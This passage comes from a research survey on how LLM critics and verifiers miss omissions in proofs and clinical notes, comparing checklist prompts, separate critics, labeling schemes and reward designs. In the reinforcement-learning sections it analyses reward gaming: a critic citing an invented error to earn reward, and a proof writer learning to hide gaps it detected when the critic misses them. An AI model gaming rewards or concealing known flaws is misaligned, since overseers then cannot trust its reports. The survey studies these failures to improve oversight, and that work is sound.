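| Nothing to attend to | Helps if the critic writes out what it expects to find | Little help if it is also a transformer | Helps by putting each expected case in the text |
| Search | Helps if a clear rule generates the cases | Helps only if it searches better | Helps a lot, since the critic no longer has to think of the cases |
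| Shared oversight | Little help | Helps, especially if the models are unrelated | Helps if someone else wrote the list |
| Wrong question | Little help unless the critic starts to ask about coverage | Little help with the same instructions | Helps by asking about coverage |

On *AbsenceBench*, reasoning raised Gemini-2.5-flash's score from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude-3.7-Sonnet's from 66.9 to 69.6. Reasoning used about 8,000 extra tokens per problem, while the original and the copy together averaged only 5,000. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models may have been rewriting the document to find the missing lines. A critic can do that with a proof only if it can reconstruct what the complete proof should contain.

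Reasoning helped far more in the experiment with 15 words and a rule. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.1 reason before writing its list, its score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, almost exactly its score when judging the words one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.88 to 0.96. This fits the search explanation well, because a model that reasons can apply the rule to each word in turn.

The improvement didn't carry over reliably to writing tests for computer programs, where the model has to work out from a description what a correct program should do. Claude Opus 4.8's score for how well its tests separated correct programs from faulty ones rose from 0.65 to 0.86 with reasoning, still below the 0.96 it reached when judging programs directly. GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.56 to 0.48, a drop that could be due to chance. A detailed check of another model's tests found that their main fault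 was specifying the wrong output, which led them to reject correct programs, so failures in test writing are an imperfect model of a forgotten case. Both experiments also had models write a list or a set of tests rather than review someone else's, so they don't show whether reasoning helps a critic notice an omission.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a different critic helps, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors of different types. The table gives the percentage of errors each critic found for four of the types.

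| Planted error | Claude Opus 4.6, new session | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 48 | 35 | 48 | 58 |
| Internal contradiction | 37 | 33 | 38 | 53 |
| Missing functionality | 19 | 17 | 14 | 21 |
| Missing handling of context | 13 | 9 | 9 | 26 |

GPT-5.4's detection rate was ten percentage points higher than Claude's for factual errors, but only two points higher for missing functionality. The Gemini and GPT critics also had the original request, which might have helped them detect what was missing. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance.

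Shared oversight can't explain the low scores for missing functionality, because the omissions were planted rather than forgotten by Claude while writing. They must be hard to find or hard to score for some other reason. A program credited critics by matching the location and wording of their comments to the planted errors. A missing function has no obvious location, so the program may have failed to credit some correct comments.

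One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of all planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so much of the gain may have come from using a stronger critic.

All four explanations predict that supplying a list of cases would help, so a success wouldn't show which one is right. A failure would be more informative, and two experiments come close to showing one. In *AbsenceBench*, the original document is a complete list of what the copy should contain, yet models still missed many deletions. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review proposed answers to the task with 15 words and a rule. It could see every candidate word and only had to check each one, but it recovered only 63.6% of the deleted words, while it caught 94.3% of the wrong ones. It also added words to 54.4% of the correct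 lists, so some of the words it recovered may have been lucky guesses.

A critic can therefore miss an omission even with the candidates in view if it doesn't check each of them. In both experiments, the model had to deal with every item in a single answer. Asking a separate question about each item would force it to check them all. Fox and colleagues tested critics that had a source document to supply the candidates, but they used clinical notes, not proofs. Chen's team did not test a checklist of what the answer should cover.

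## Do checklists and coverage prompts help critics find omissions?

Telling a critic to look for omissions mostly makes it more likely to find fault with any text. In the best controlled test so far, critics improved substantially when they listed the specific items a complete text should contain and then checked for each one. That test used clinical notes, where the items come from a transcript. There is much less evidence for proofs, where the critic has to work out the items itself.

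### Four ways to ask for completeness

Take the claim that n² always leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3, and a proof that forgets remainder 2. A prompt could direct the critic towards the gap in four ways:

| Design | Instruction to the critic |
|---|---|
| Completeness instruction | Check each step. Also check that the proof is complete. |
| General checklist | Did the solver deal with zero, equality, endpoints, symmetry and both directions? |
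| List of required cases | Does the proof treat remainder 0? Remainder 1? Remainder 2? |
| Separate critics | One critic checks only the calculations. Another checks only whether the cases cover everything. |

With the completeness instruction, the critic has to search for missing cases on its own. A general checklist narrows the search, but it is the same for every problem, and none of the five items here mentions remainders. A list of required cases includes the missing remainder if whoever writes the list thinks of it. Writing the list before reading the solution is safer, because a solution that opens with "there are two cases" may lead the critic to list only those two. Separate critics each have less to look for, but the one that checks case splits still has to identify remainder 2.

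### A controlled test on clinical notes

Fox and colleagues tested critics on 495 pairs of notes, each made up of a sound note and a copy with one fault. In 293 pairs the copy lacked a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it had an added or altered fact. The critic read the consultation transcript along with the note.

The team scored critics in two ways. The first, the paired score, is the share of pairs in which the critic rated the faulty note below the sound one. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5. This measure is generous because a critic in real use has no sound copy for comparison. The second is the detection rate on single notes, which the team read alongside the false alarm rate.

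The team began with eight versions of an ordinary critic that reads the note and gives one overall judgment:

| Told to check | Answer | Readings | Paired score, written errors | Paired score, omissions | Detection rate, omissions | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
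| Accuracy and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every version did far better on written errors than on omissions. Telling the simplest critic to check for completeness raised its detection rate from 9.6% to 40.3% and its false alarm rate from 8.9% to 31.8%. Most of the change came from flagging more notes of every kind, so a test on faulty notes alone would have misleadingly shown a fourfold improvement. Asking for a score reduced flags on both sound and faulty notes. Using eight readings instead of one raised the paired score for omissions by only about 0.04.

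Explicitly telling a critic to report omissions did help. The prompt for a critic that Fox's team already used in production included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered the detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1%, while the instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. Even with that instruction, the critic missed about three-quarters of the omissions. All three versions wrongly flagged 12.1% of sound notes.

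The team also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points on the notes used to choose it, but scored 2.3 points below the original on new notes. Another gained almost nothing on new notes. During these searches the critic had to answer without reasoning first, which later turned out to matter.

The failure on single notes also depends partly on the model. The main tests used a GPT model. A Gemini model with the same completeness prompt and a 0 to 10 score detected about 20% of omissions, with a false alarm rate of at most 3.6%, but it still did much worse on omissions than on written errors. Gemini could not run with reasoning switched off, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the reasoning made the difference.

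### Listing the facts and checking each one

Two methods worked better, and both turn the open question "is anything missing?" into a series of closed checks. One is a pipeline:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second stage removes unsupported and duplicate facts, then grades how serious it would be to omit each one. About 38 facts remain.
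3. The critic decides whether the note contains each fact, and a further check reviews the facts it calls absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

It detected 24.6% of omissions with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. The team chose the flagging rule after seeing results from part of the set, but the detection rate on the remaining notes was slightly higher, at 27.8%.

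The other method uses a prompt that GEPA generated in an early search. With this prompt, the critic lists the facts in the transcript and checks the note for each. The early search ran the critic without reasoning, and it did little better than the ordinary critics. When allowed to reason at length, the critic gave most sound notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the team flagged any lower score and took the majority of three runs. This detected 36.9% of omissions with a false alarm rate of 6.2%.

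Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes each have an omission like the ones tested. These rates would give:

| Critic | Faulty notes flagged, out of 200 | Sound notes flagged, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and completeness, one yes/no answer | 81 | 254 |
| Pipeline | 49 | 22 |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 74 | 50 |

The ordinary critic finds the most omissions, but three in four of its flags are false. The pipeline costs about ten times as much per note as the single prompt ($0.45 compared with $0.046), but each of its flags specifies the missing fact, while the single prompt gives only a score.

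Fox's team then looked at which ingredient mattered, using 131 omission pairs that the optimiser had never seen:

| What the critic was given | Paired score, omissions |
|---|---|
| One open question | 0.570 |
| The same question and a list of facts | 0.634 |
| The same question and room to reason | 0.670 |
| The same question, a list and room to reason | 0.699 |
| A list and a separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 |

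The list alone accounts for about 30% of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786, though that figure comes from a single run. The separate verdicts account for most of the rest. This fits the failures on supplied lists in the simpler tasks, where models could see every candidate but gave one combined answer. Reasoning helps, but not reliably, since it added 0.123 to the optimised prompt's paired score but only 0.013 to that of the team's detailed handwritten prompt.

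Detection also depends on how the verdicts are combined. A note missing one fact out of 38 still contains 97% of them. Sound notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with omissions averaged 92.9%, so a threshold on coverage separates them poorly. On the held-out notes, at a false alarm rate of 2.1%, averaging the verdicts detected 7.6% of omissions, while applying the rule about critical facts to the same verdicts detected 20.6%.

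That rule works only if the list distinguishes essential items from optional ones. When the team also flagged notes for missing less serious facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but false alarms rose to 35.7%. A cruder method checked about 62 ungraded facts and flagged any note that didn't cover them all, including 98.7% of sound notes.

### What the closed checks still miss

The pipeline's coverage score is poor at detecting written errors. Its paired score for them was 0.661, below all eight ordinary critics, because adding an invented statement doesn't remove any expected fact. A critic of this kind also needs an ordinary accuracy check. The single prompt scored 0.978 on written errors.

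Both methods missed nearly all omissions when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, a doctor might omit a finding from the examination section but mention it in the assessment. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. These are arguably the least harmful omissions, since someone who reads the whole note can still find the fact. But the fact was usually under a different heading, so someone who reads only the examination section would miss it.

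A proof can create the same problem by mentioning a case without proving it. If the introduction says "we consider remainders 0, 1 and 2" but the proof covers only 0 and 1, a critic checking for remainder 2 may see it mentioned in the introduction and answer "present". The question should therefore be whether the proof contains an argument for the case, not just a mention of it.

The result may also be circular, because Fox's team built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts and the pipeline works the same way. But the cruder method with 62 facts used different prompts and had a similar paired score, which suggests that the result isn't specific to the pipeline. A physician who didn't know which critic had said what also agreed with the pipeline on all ten notes where it and an ordinary critic disagreed, though the physician had co-written the study.

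Real notes from commercial systems were harder to check. Under the original rules, the false alarm rate was 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single prompt. After the team reset the single prompt's threshold, it detected 32.2% of notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. An ordinary critic detected 29.9%, with a false alarm rate of 9.8%, so the single prompt's remaining advantage was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms.

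### Verification prompts for proofs

Most prompts for proofs rely on a general demand for rigor. The best-known prompt, by Huang and Yang, casts the critic as a strict olympiad grader and tells it to accept a solution only if every step is rigorously justified. The critic works through the solution in order and labels each problem a critical error or a justification gap. After a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on the error. After a gap, where the step's conclusion may still be right, it assumes the conclusion is true and checks the rest.

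The critic must quote the phrase or equation where each problem occurs. For a missing case, the critic would usually quote the conclusion the solver drew from the incomplete cases. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar procedure, in which the model writes an error report that identifies where the errors are.

The prompt also forbids the critic from correcting errors or filling gaps. This is sensible because a critic that does a missing calculation may fail to report that the solver left it out. But the rule also makes it harder to judge how serious a gap is, because the answer can depend on the result of the missing calculation.

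Huang and Yang report that their critic seldom misses critical errors but sometimes flags gaps that mathematicians would consider trivial. They didn't measure how often either happens. An optional review step removes mistaken objections before they reach the solver. They also instruct the solver to state when it has proved only some cases, or has found a bound without showing that anything attains it. A solver that follows this instruction would disclose such omissions itself, leaving fewer for the critic to find.

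*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* provides a direct comparison of prompts. The team tested Huang and Yang's prompt against a general one adapted from *ProcessBench* and one from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written proofs graded by people. These results are for 429 competition proofs, with a majority vote over five readings:

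| Model and prompt | Sound proofs accepted | Faulty proofs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, general | 67% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Open Proof Corpus | 79% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Huang and Yang | 26% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B, general | 87% | 67% |
| Qwen3-30B, Open Proof Corpus | 91% | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B, Huang and Yang | 56% | 24% |

Huang and Yang's prompt lets far fewer faulty proofs through, but with gpt-oss-120b it also rejects three-quarters of the sound ones. That rejection rate may be acceptable when a solver can keep trying until a proof passes, but the prompt would be a poor way to grade students.

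Some of those rejections come from differences in grading standards. The team counted a proof as sound if experts scored it 6 or 7 out of 7, so a proof with a small gap could qualify. Huang and Yang's prompt requires full rigor, while the Open Proof Corpus prompt calls for a small deduction when a missing edge case is easily settled. A critic could therefore notice the same missing case under both prompts and reject the proof under only one. The comparison covers errors of every type, so it doesn't show whether either prompt helps the critic notice omissions.

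Checking steps separately had a similar effect to the stricter prompt. When gpt-oss-120b judged each step in its own call and rejected a proof for any faulty step, the share of accepted proofs that were faulty fell from 26% to 11%. But it accepted only 36% of sound proofs, down from 79%.

### Separate critics for separate faults

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, divided the work by type of fault. Their benchmark, IneqMath, asks for the best constant in an inequality or for the relation between two expressions. One critic compares the final answer with the key, and four others each look for a single flaw in the reasoning. The team compared their verdicts with human labels on 80 solutions:

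| Critic | What it looks for | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Toy case | A general conclusion drawn from a few special values | 91% |
| Logical gap | A skipped step or unsupported claim | 96% |
| Numerical approximation | A rounded value used where the proof needs an exact one | 96% |
| Numerical computation | An arithmetic mistake, checked by running code | 71% |

The toy case critic comes closest to looking for missing cases. In one example, a solver tries a = b = c and gets 1, tries a = 0 with b = c = 1 and gets 2, and concludes that the expression is always at least 1. The critic rejects this solution, which leaves out almost every case. The critic's prompt allows special values for other purposes, such as showing that an inequality fails, because one counterexample is enough for that.

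The prompts also keep the critics from duplicating each other's work. The logical gap critic, for instance, ignores arguments from special values because the toy case critic handles them. A single critic asked to judge everything agreed poorly with people on the same 80 solutions. That supports specialization, but the comparison is biased toward the separate critics because the team used those solutions to help choose which model to run for each critic.

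In the clinical study, though, dividing the judgment into parts didn't help one critic with absent facts. It scored notes on several separate quality dimensions, and its paired score was 0.568 for omissions and 0.890 for written errors. This result is compatible with IneqMath's if IneqMath's critics do well because the errors they look for usually leave some evidence in the text. A solver who generalizes from two examples writes down both the examples and the conclusion, so the critic can quote them.

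A reference solution in IneqMath's own training set shows what the four critics could overlook. The task is to find the largest constant C that is a lower bound for

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²)

over all real a, b and c. The solution uses Minkowski's inequality to show that the sum is at least 3√2/2, and gives that as the answer. It never shows that the sum can equal 3√2/2, which it does at a = b = c = 1/2. The accompanying statement of Minkowski's inequality also requires positive numbers, while 1 − b can be negative. Both gaps are easy to repair, since this form of the inequality holds for all real numbers. A general checklist with "equality" and "conditions of theorems" on it would point to both.

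More critics also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a solution has to satisfy four critics, and each independently rejects 5% of sound solutions, together they reject 19%.

*QED* puts checks for omissions before the step-by-step check. Its critic first compares the original problem, word by word, with the claim that the proof establishes. It then checks whether the proof addresses every part of the problem and whether each cited theorem's conditions hold. The step-by-step check runs only if the proof passes these. If a proof that n² + n is always even covers only even n, for example, this order makes sense because even a flawless check of the steps would be wasted effort.

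### A coverage prompt worked by hand

The clinical results suggest a prompt that lists requirements first, then asks for a separate verdict on each. For a proof, it could read:

> 1. Read only the problem. List every claim that a complete solution must establish. If the problem says "find all", include "every proposed answer works" and "nothing else works".
> 2. For each claim, list the cases that could behave differently. If there is a choice, such as a sign, ask whether that choice can change from one input to another.
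> 3. Now read the solution. Whenever it divides, squares, splits into cases, assumes something without loss of generality or applies a theorem, add the condition that step requires to your list.
> 4. Check each item separately. If the solution contains an argument that establishes it, quote the argument and answer "present". Otherwise, answer "absent". A sentence that only asserts the item doesn't count. Do not supply a missing argument yet.
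> 5. For each absent item, try to supply the missing argument or look for a counterexample. Say whether the omission is routine or essential.
> 6. Reject the solution if an essential item is absent.

Suppose the problem is to find every function f on the real numbers with f(x)² = x² for all x, and the solution is:

1. Taking square roots gives f(x) = x or f(x) = −x.
2. Both functions work, since x² = x² and (−x)² = x².
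3. So the solutions are f(x) = x and f(x) = −x.

Following the prompt by hand gives this list:

| Item | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both proposed functions work | present | Step 2 checks them |
| The argument covers x = 0 | present | Both options in step 1 give f(0) = 0 |
| The square root allows for both signs | present | Step 1 includes both |
| The argument covers functions that use x at some inputs and −x at others | absent | No step mentions them |
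| No other function works | absent | Step 3 only asserts it |

For the fifth instruction, the critic can try f(x) = |x|, which satisfies the equation but isn't on the solver's list. The omission is therefore essential, and the answer is wrong. The complete answer is every function f(x) = s(x)·x, where s(x) is 1 or −1 and can be chosen separately for each x. These functions all work because s(x)² = 1, and step 1 shows that there are no others.

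A critic told only to check completeness could see both signs in step 1 and be satisfied. The five-item general checklist isn't much better. Zero causes no trouble, there are no endpoints, and replacing f with −f just swaps the two answers. Only the "both directions" item leads to the gap, and a careless critic could mark it as checked by pointing to step 1 again.

The prompt succeeds here partly because its second instruction, written by someone who already knew about the pointwise trap, is to check whether a sign can change from one input to another. The example shows how the checks fit together, but not how often a model would carry them out correctly.

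The wording of checklist items also affects how often critics raise false alarms. For x² = 3x, a list might include "the solver treats x = 0 separately". A solver who rewrites the equation as x(x − 3) = 0 finds both solutions without doing that, so a critic following the list would wrongly report an omission. "The argument accounts for x = 0" is a better item because it doesn't prescribe a method.

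### Where do a proof's required cases come from?

A transcript contains the facts that a clinical note should record. When Fox's team extracted facts from consultations they had written, they recovered 646 of the 650 they had listed, after discarding a few extractions that failed a quality check. A problem statement rarely contains the cases that a solution must cover. If a list of cases includes the missing one with probability r, and the critic recognizes it as absent with probability c, the detection rate is r × c, ignoring lucky guesses. With c = 0.9, a nearly complete list gives a rate of about 90%, but a list that includes the missing case only 40% of the time gives 36%.

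The list is easy to write for routine splits, such as remainders, but other cases appear only partway through a solution. In the olympiad problem f(f(x)² + f(y)) = x·f(x) + y, nothing suggests a choice of sign until the solver derives f(x)² = x². A critic that has read only the problem could list "no other function works", but probably not functions that equal x at some points and −x at others. In the forum problem, the critic needs to check whether f can be zero at some other point, but this question arises only because the solver chose to divide by f(x).

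The third instruction in the prompt is meant for such cases. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses a more systematic version, in which a model turns each move in a proof into a statement to check. For a case split, the statement can be that the cases cover every possibility. This should help when the solver explicitly splits into cases, unless the model that writes the statement also overlooks a case and describes the split too narrowly.

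*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) instead takes its requirements from the problem's objective, for example that the solver's proposed answer must equal the complete answer. Every requirement must follow from some key claim in the solution, which the critic then has to verify. For x² = 3x, the requirement would be that the proposed set contains every solution. A critic can write that requirement without knowing that x = 0 is a solution, but it then has to verify the claim that supports it. For a problem such as "find every function", that can be as hard as solving the problem.

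Someone who knows a solution can supply the checklist. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gives the critic a reference solution and a marking scheme for the specific problem, but describes the scheme as advisory. The grading prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena evaluation platform, requires the critic to follow the scheme. Both give valid alternative methods equivalent credit, which avoids penalizing the solver who factors x² = 3x.

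Marking schemes can be incomplete too. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes common mistakes, or "pitfalls", in its marking schemes. A second model is given the correct answer and checks whether each item is accurate, relevant and properly labeled. This can remove bad items, but checking items one at a time can't reveal that a pitfall is missing.

Comparing grading prompts gives some idea of how much a supplied list helps. Adding a marking scheme to the Open Proof Corpus prompt cut the share of Qwen3-30B's accepted proofs that were faulty from 61% to 39%, but the share of sound proofs it accepted also fell, from 91% to 85%. For gpt-oss-120b, the faulty share of accepted proofs fell from 26% to 20%, and the share of sound proofs accepted hardly changed. Experts had graded these proofs using a marking scheme, so a critic that also used one would naturally agree with them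 more often. On another set of 204 proofs, adding a marking scheme made little difference for either model.

Even a full solution may not be enough for a critic to catch faulty proofs. In a separate trial, GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 faulty proofs of two hard olympiad problems, and giving it a correct solution didn't fix this. These trials include all types of error, not just omissions, and the basic prompt asks for one overall judgment instead of a verdict on each item. In the clinical study, using a list to make one overall judgment produced less than a third of the improvement that came from judging each item.

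## How does training shape what critics overlook?

Training labels often depend on whether a solution reaches the right answer, so a critic trained on them can learn to accept an incomplete argument. The best-supported remedy is to reward the critic for its reasons as well as its verdicts, but the experiments supporting this remedy don't separate omissions from other errors.

### Labels from completed solutions

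Paying people to label steps is expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, labeled them automatically. They define a good step as one from which a solver can still reach the correct answer. To label a step, they gave a model the problem and the solution up to that point, had it finish the solution eight times, and compared the answers with the key. If k of N completions are right, the label can follow either of two rules:

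- fractional rule: the label is k/N
- any-success rule: the label is "correct" if k is at least 1, and "incorrect" otherwise

The team used the any-success rule, which fits the usual way of training a language model, and found that the choice of rule did not substantially affect the critic's performance.

Suppose a problem asks which remainders n² can leave when divided by 3. A solver checks remainder 0, which gives 0, and remainder 1, which gives 1, then answers "0 and 1" without checking remainder 2. Remainder 2 also gives 1, so a completion gets the right answer whether or not it includes that case. If the completions contain no other mistakes, every step earns the best possible label under both rules, including the last step, where the solver draws a conclusion about every n from two of the three cases. Nothing remains to be completed after that step, so its label depends only on whether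 the answer matches the key.

A lost solution is different because it changes the answer. Suppose a solver divides x² = 3x by x, and only one of the eight completions from that point recovers the solution x = 0.

| Step | Completions that reach 0 and 3 | Fractional label | Any-success label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by x gives x = 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | correct |
| So the only solution is x = 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | incorrect |

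The critic learns that the final answer is wrong, but under the any-success rule it also learns that the division was correct. More completions make this mislabeling more likely. If each one has an independent 1 in 8 chance of restoring x = 0, the division is labeled "correct" 41% of the time with four completions, 66% with eight and almost always with 64. Wang, Li and colleagues compared their labels with human ones on 160 steps from grade-school problems. The any-success labels were 86% accurate with four completions and became less accurate with more.

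The fractional rule avoids that problem, but it measures how easily a solver can recover from a step. A stronger model that restored x = 0 nine times out of ten would give the division a label of 0.9. Omissions may be especially easy to recover from, since the model only has to add something, whereas after a miscalculation it has to contradict an earlier line.

None of this matters much if the critic is used only to pick right answers. Training with rewards from a *Math-Shepherd* critic raised one small model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. But *Math-Shepherd*'s labeling method can't label a proof that has no final answer, and Pandit and colleagues object that it only measures whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct.

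Critics trained this way also do poorly at locating errors. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists a *ProcessBench* average of 31.5 for a *Math-Shepherd* critic and 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose training labels came partly from a model that judged the steps directly. The Qwen critic also had more than three times as much training data, so the labels may explain only part of the difference.

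### A prompt that limits the critic to written steps

Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM, a critic that writes out its checking, on critiques that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote of solutions from PRM800K. Their prompt for these critiques included the instruction "If the solution is incomplete, only critique the steps that are provided." They also instructed QwQ-32B-Preview to stop once it found an incorrect step.

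The first instruction makes sense for the partial solutions in the training data. Process reward models often have to judge a solution before it is finished, when it would be useless to object that the answer is missing. But the prompt doesn't distinguish a solution still in progress from one that is presented as complete but lacks a case. A model could reasonably take the instruction to mean that it should ignore both.

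The team then kept 1,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. PRM800K's labelers marked the answer line bad if a case was missing, so those labels should include some omissions. But a critique of such a solution survives the filter only if QwQ rejected that same line. The team sampled four critiques of each solution. Suppose QwQ catches a miscalculation 70% of the time and a missing case 10% of the time. If the four critiques were independent, at least one would be right for 99% of the miscalculations but only 34% of the missing cases. Filtering would therefore make omissions even rarer in the training data. The real loss could be larger, because the team sampled with very little randomness, which makes the four critiques similar.

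A looser filter would probably be worse for teaching critics to catch omissions. In another experiment, Khalifa's team ignored the step labels and kept every critique whose final verdict on the answer was correct. This gave 128,000 critiques instead of 65,000, but the resulting critic was clearly worse at guiding a solver to right answers. This filter keeps a critique that overlooks a missing case whenever the answer is right.

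### Labels past the first error

Training data usually include the steps of a faulty solution only up to its first error. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, argue that this no longer suits models that often notice and correct their own mistakes. They tested process reward models on solutions with correct answers, some error-free and others with errors the solver had later fixed. The *Math-Shepherd* model accepted 79% of the error-free solutions and 27% of the corrected ones.

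Their remedy is to label every step by two rules. A step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect, which they call error propagation. A step that fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach is correct, which they call error cessation. For a solver who divides x² = 3x by x and later notices the lost solution, the labels would be:

| Step | First-error label | Label under the two rules |
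|---|---|---|
| Dividing by x gives x = 3 | incorrect | incorrect |
| So 3 is the only solution | none | incorrect |
| But x = 0 also works, since both sides are 0 | none | correct |
| The solutions are 0 and 3 | none | correct |

A critic can learn from these labels what repairing an omission looks like. The labels could also record a case that a solver omits after making and fixing an early mistake. A first-error label would not show that omission.

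However, the rules don't mention missing cases, and the team had a reasoning model apply them to 1.7 million training samples. If that model overlooks a case, it labels the conclusion correct and the new critic learns the same mistake. Yang, He and colleagues found a modest overall gain when they trained critics on the same solutions with each kind of label. The critic trained on their labels picked a correct answer from 64 attempts 78.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on completion labels. Their labels also avoid one source of inconsistency, since completion labels depend on which model completes the solution. Two completion models gave the same label to only 79% of steps, and they agreed less on longer solutions.

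### Deleting a case from a sound proof

Researchers can also create omissions by removing part of a sound proof, but they more commonly change what the proof says. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) describes a dataset made by planting errors in correct Lean proofs, in which 59.5% of the faulty proofs contain a substituted theorem. Training on such data gives a critic practice mainly with errors of commission.

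*LeanTutor* (2026), which presents a proof tutor, includes an algorithm for deleting steps. If a proof has more than four steps, the algorithm randomly removes one of the three steps before the last. Since it selects by position alone, it may remove an essential argument or a line of routine algebra. A critic trained to reject proofs with either kind of gap would raise false alarms about proofs that only skip routine steps. *ProofNet++* (2025) comes closer to testing for missing cases, because its planted errors include incomplete cases in formal proofs by induction.

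A check used in *DAISY* (2025) could filter out harmless deletions. The paper studies programs in Dafny, a language with a tool that proves that a program meets its specification. Programmers sometimes have to help the tool by adding assertions, which are intermediate facts for it to prove. *DAISY* deleted assertions one at a time and kept an example only if the proof then failed. It used these examples to test a system that restores assertions, not to train critics, but the same filter would work for any proof that software can check.

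Deleting a case from a correct proof creates a training example in which the deleted line records what the critic should name. For example, a proof that n² leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3 could lose the case where n leaves remainder 2. If the first line still announces three cases, the critic can find the fault by counting, so that line has to change as well. The training data should also include the original proof, so that the critic can't succeed by rejecting every proof of this kind, and some harmless deletions, such as a case that another case already covers by symmetry.

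Even careful deletions may not resemble real oversights. Whoever wrote the original proof knew about the deleted case, and the rest of the argument may still reflect that. A solver who forgot the case would probably have written a proof that was more consistent without it.

### Rewards for the right reason

Reinforcement learning lets a critic try many critiques and strengthens whatever earns a high reward. If only the verdict counts, a critic can reject an incomplete proof for an imaginary algebra mistake and still earn full reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues found this weakness in their first design for DeepSeekMath-V2, where the reward was 1 minus the difference between the critic's score and the expert's. They fixed it by training a second model, which they call a meta-verifier, to rate whether the problems in a critique exist and justify its score. The new reward is the product of the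 two:

reward = (1 − |critic's score − expert's score|) × rating of the reasons

A critique also has to follow the required format to earn anything. Suppose experts gave a proof 0 because it omits an essential case:

| Critique | Critic's score | Reward for the score | Rating of the reasons | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missing case | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents an algebra mistake | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
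| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 | any | 0 |

With this reward, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied those ratings, so some of the rise may reflect its biases. It checks only the problems a critique reports. If a proof contains both a fatal miscalculation and a missing case, the critic can earn full reward by reporting only the miscalculation.

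An omission that the critic misses can also affect later training. In the last two rounds, Shao, Luo and colleagues replaced human labels with automatic ones. The critic analyzed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every analysis that reported a problem. If it confirmed no problems, the proof received a label of 1, meaning complete and rigorous. The team found that these labels agreed well with expert judgments. Still, a proof with a missing case that no analysis mentioned would have entered the training data labeled as complete.

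Such a miss also affects the proof writer, which the team trained to assess its own work. The writer's reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the self-assessment's score. Suppose a proof omits a case and deserves 0.5. If the critic detects the gap, the writer receives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.62 for reporting it and at most 0.50 for rating the proof perfect. If the critic misses the gap and gives the proof 1, the writer receives at most 0.88 for reporting it and can receive 1.00 for rating the proof perfect. The critic's misses can therefore train the writer not to report gaps it has detected.

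Kong and colleagues give the clearest evidence that rewarding reasons helps. They started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B and added parts of their training method one at a time, using about 2,000 expert annotations in all. These results are for the 94 proofs they held out, counting only whether the verdict was right:

| Training | Sound proofs accepted | Faulty proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
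| None | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and reason | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More expert annotations | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |

When the critic's reason was also rewarded, the critic rejected 4.8 percentage points more of the faulty proofs and no more of the sound ones. The set is small, so this is a difference of fewer than five proofs. Adding annotations mainly made the critic stricter, because most of the new examples were faulty proofs.

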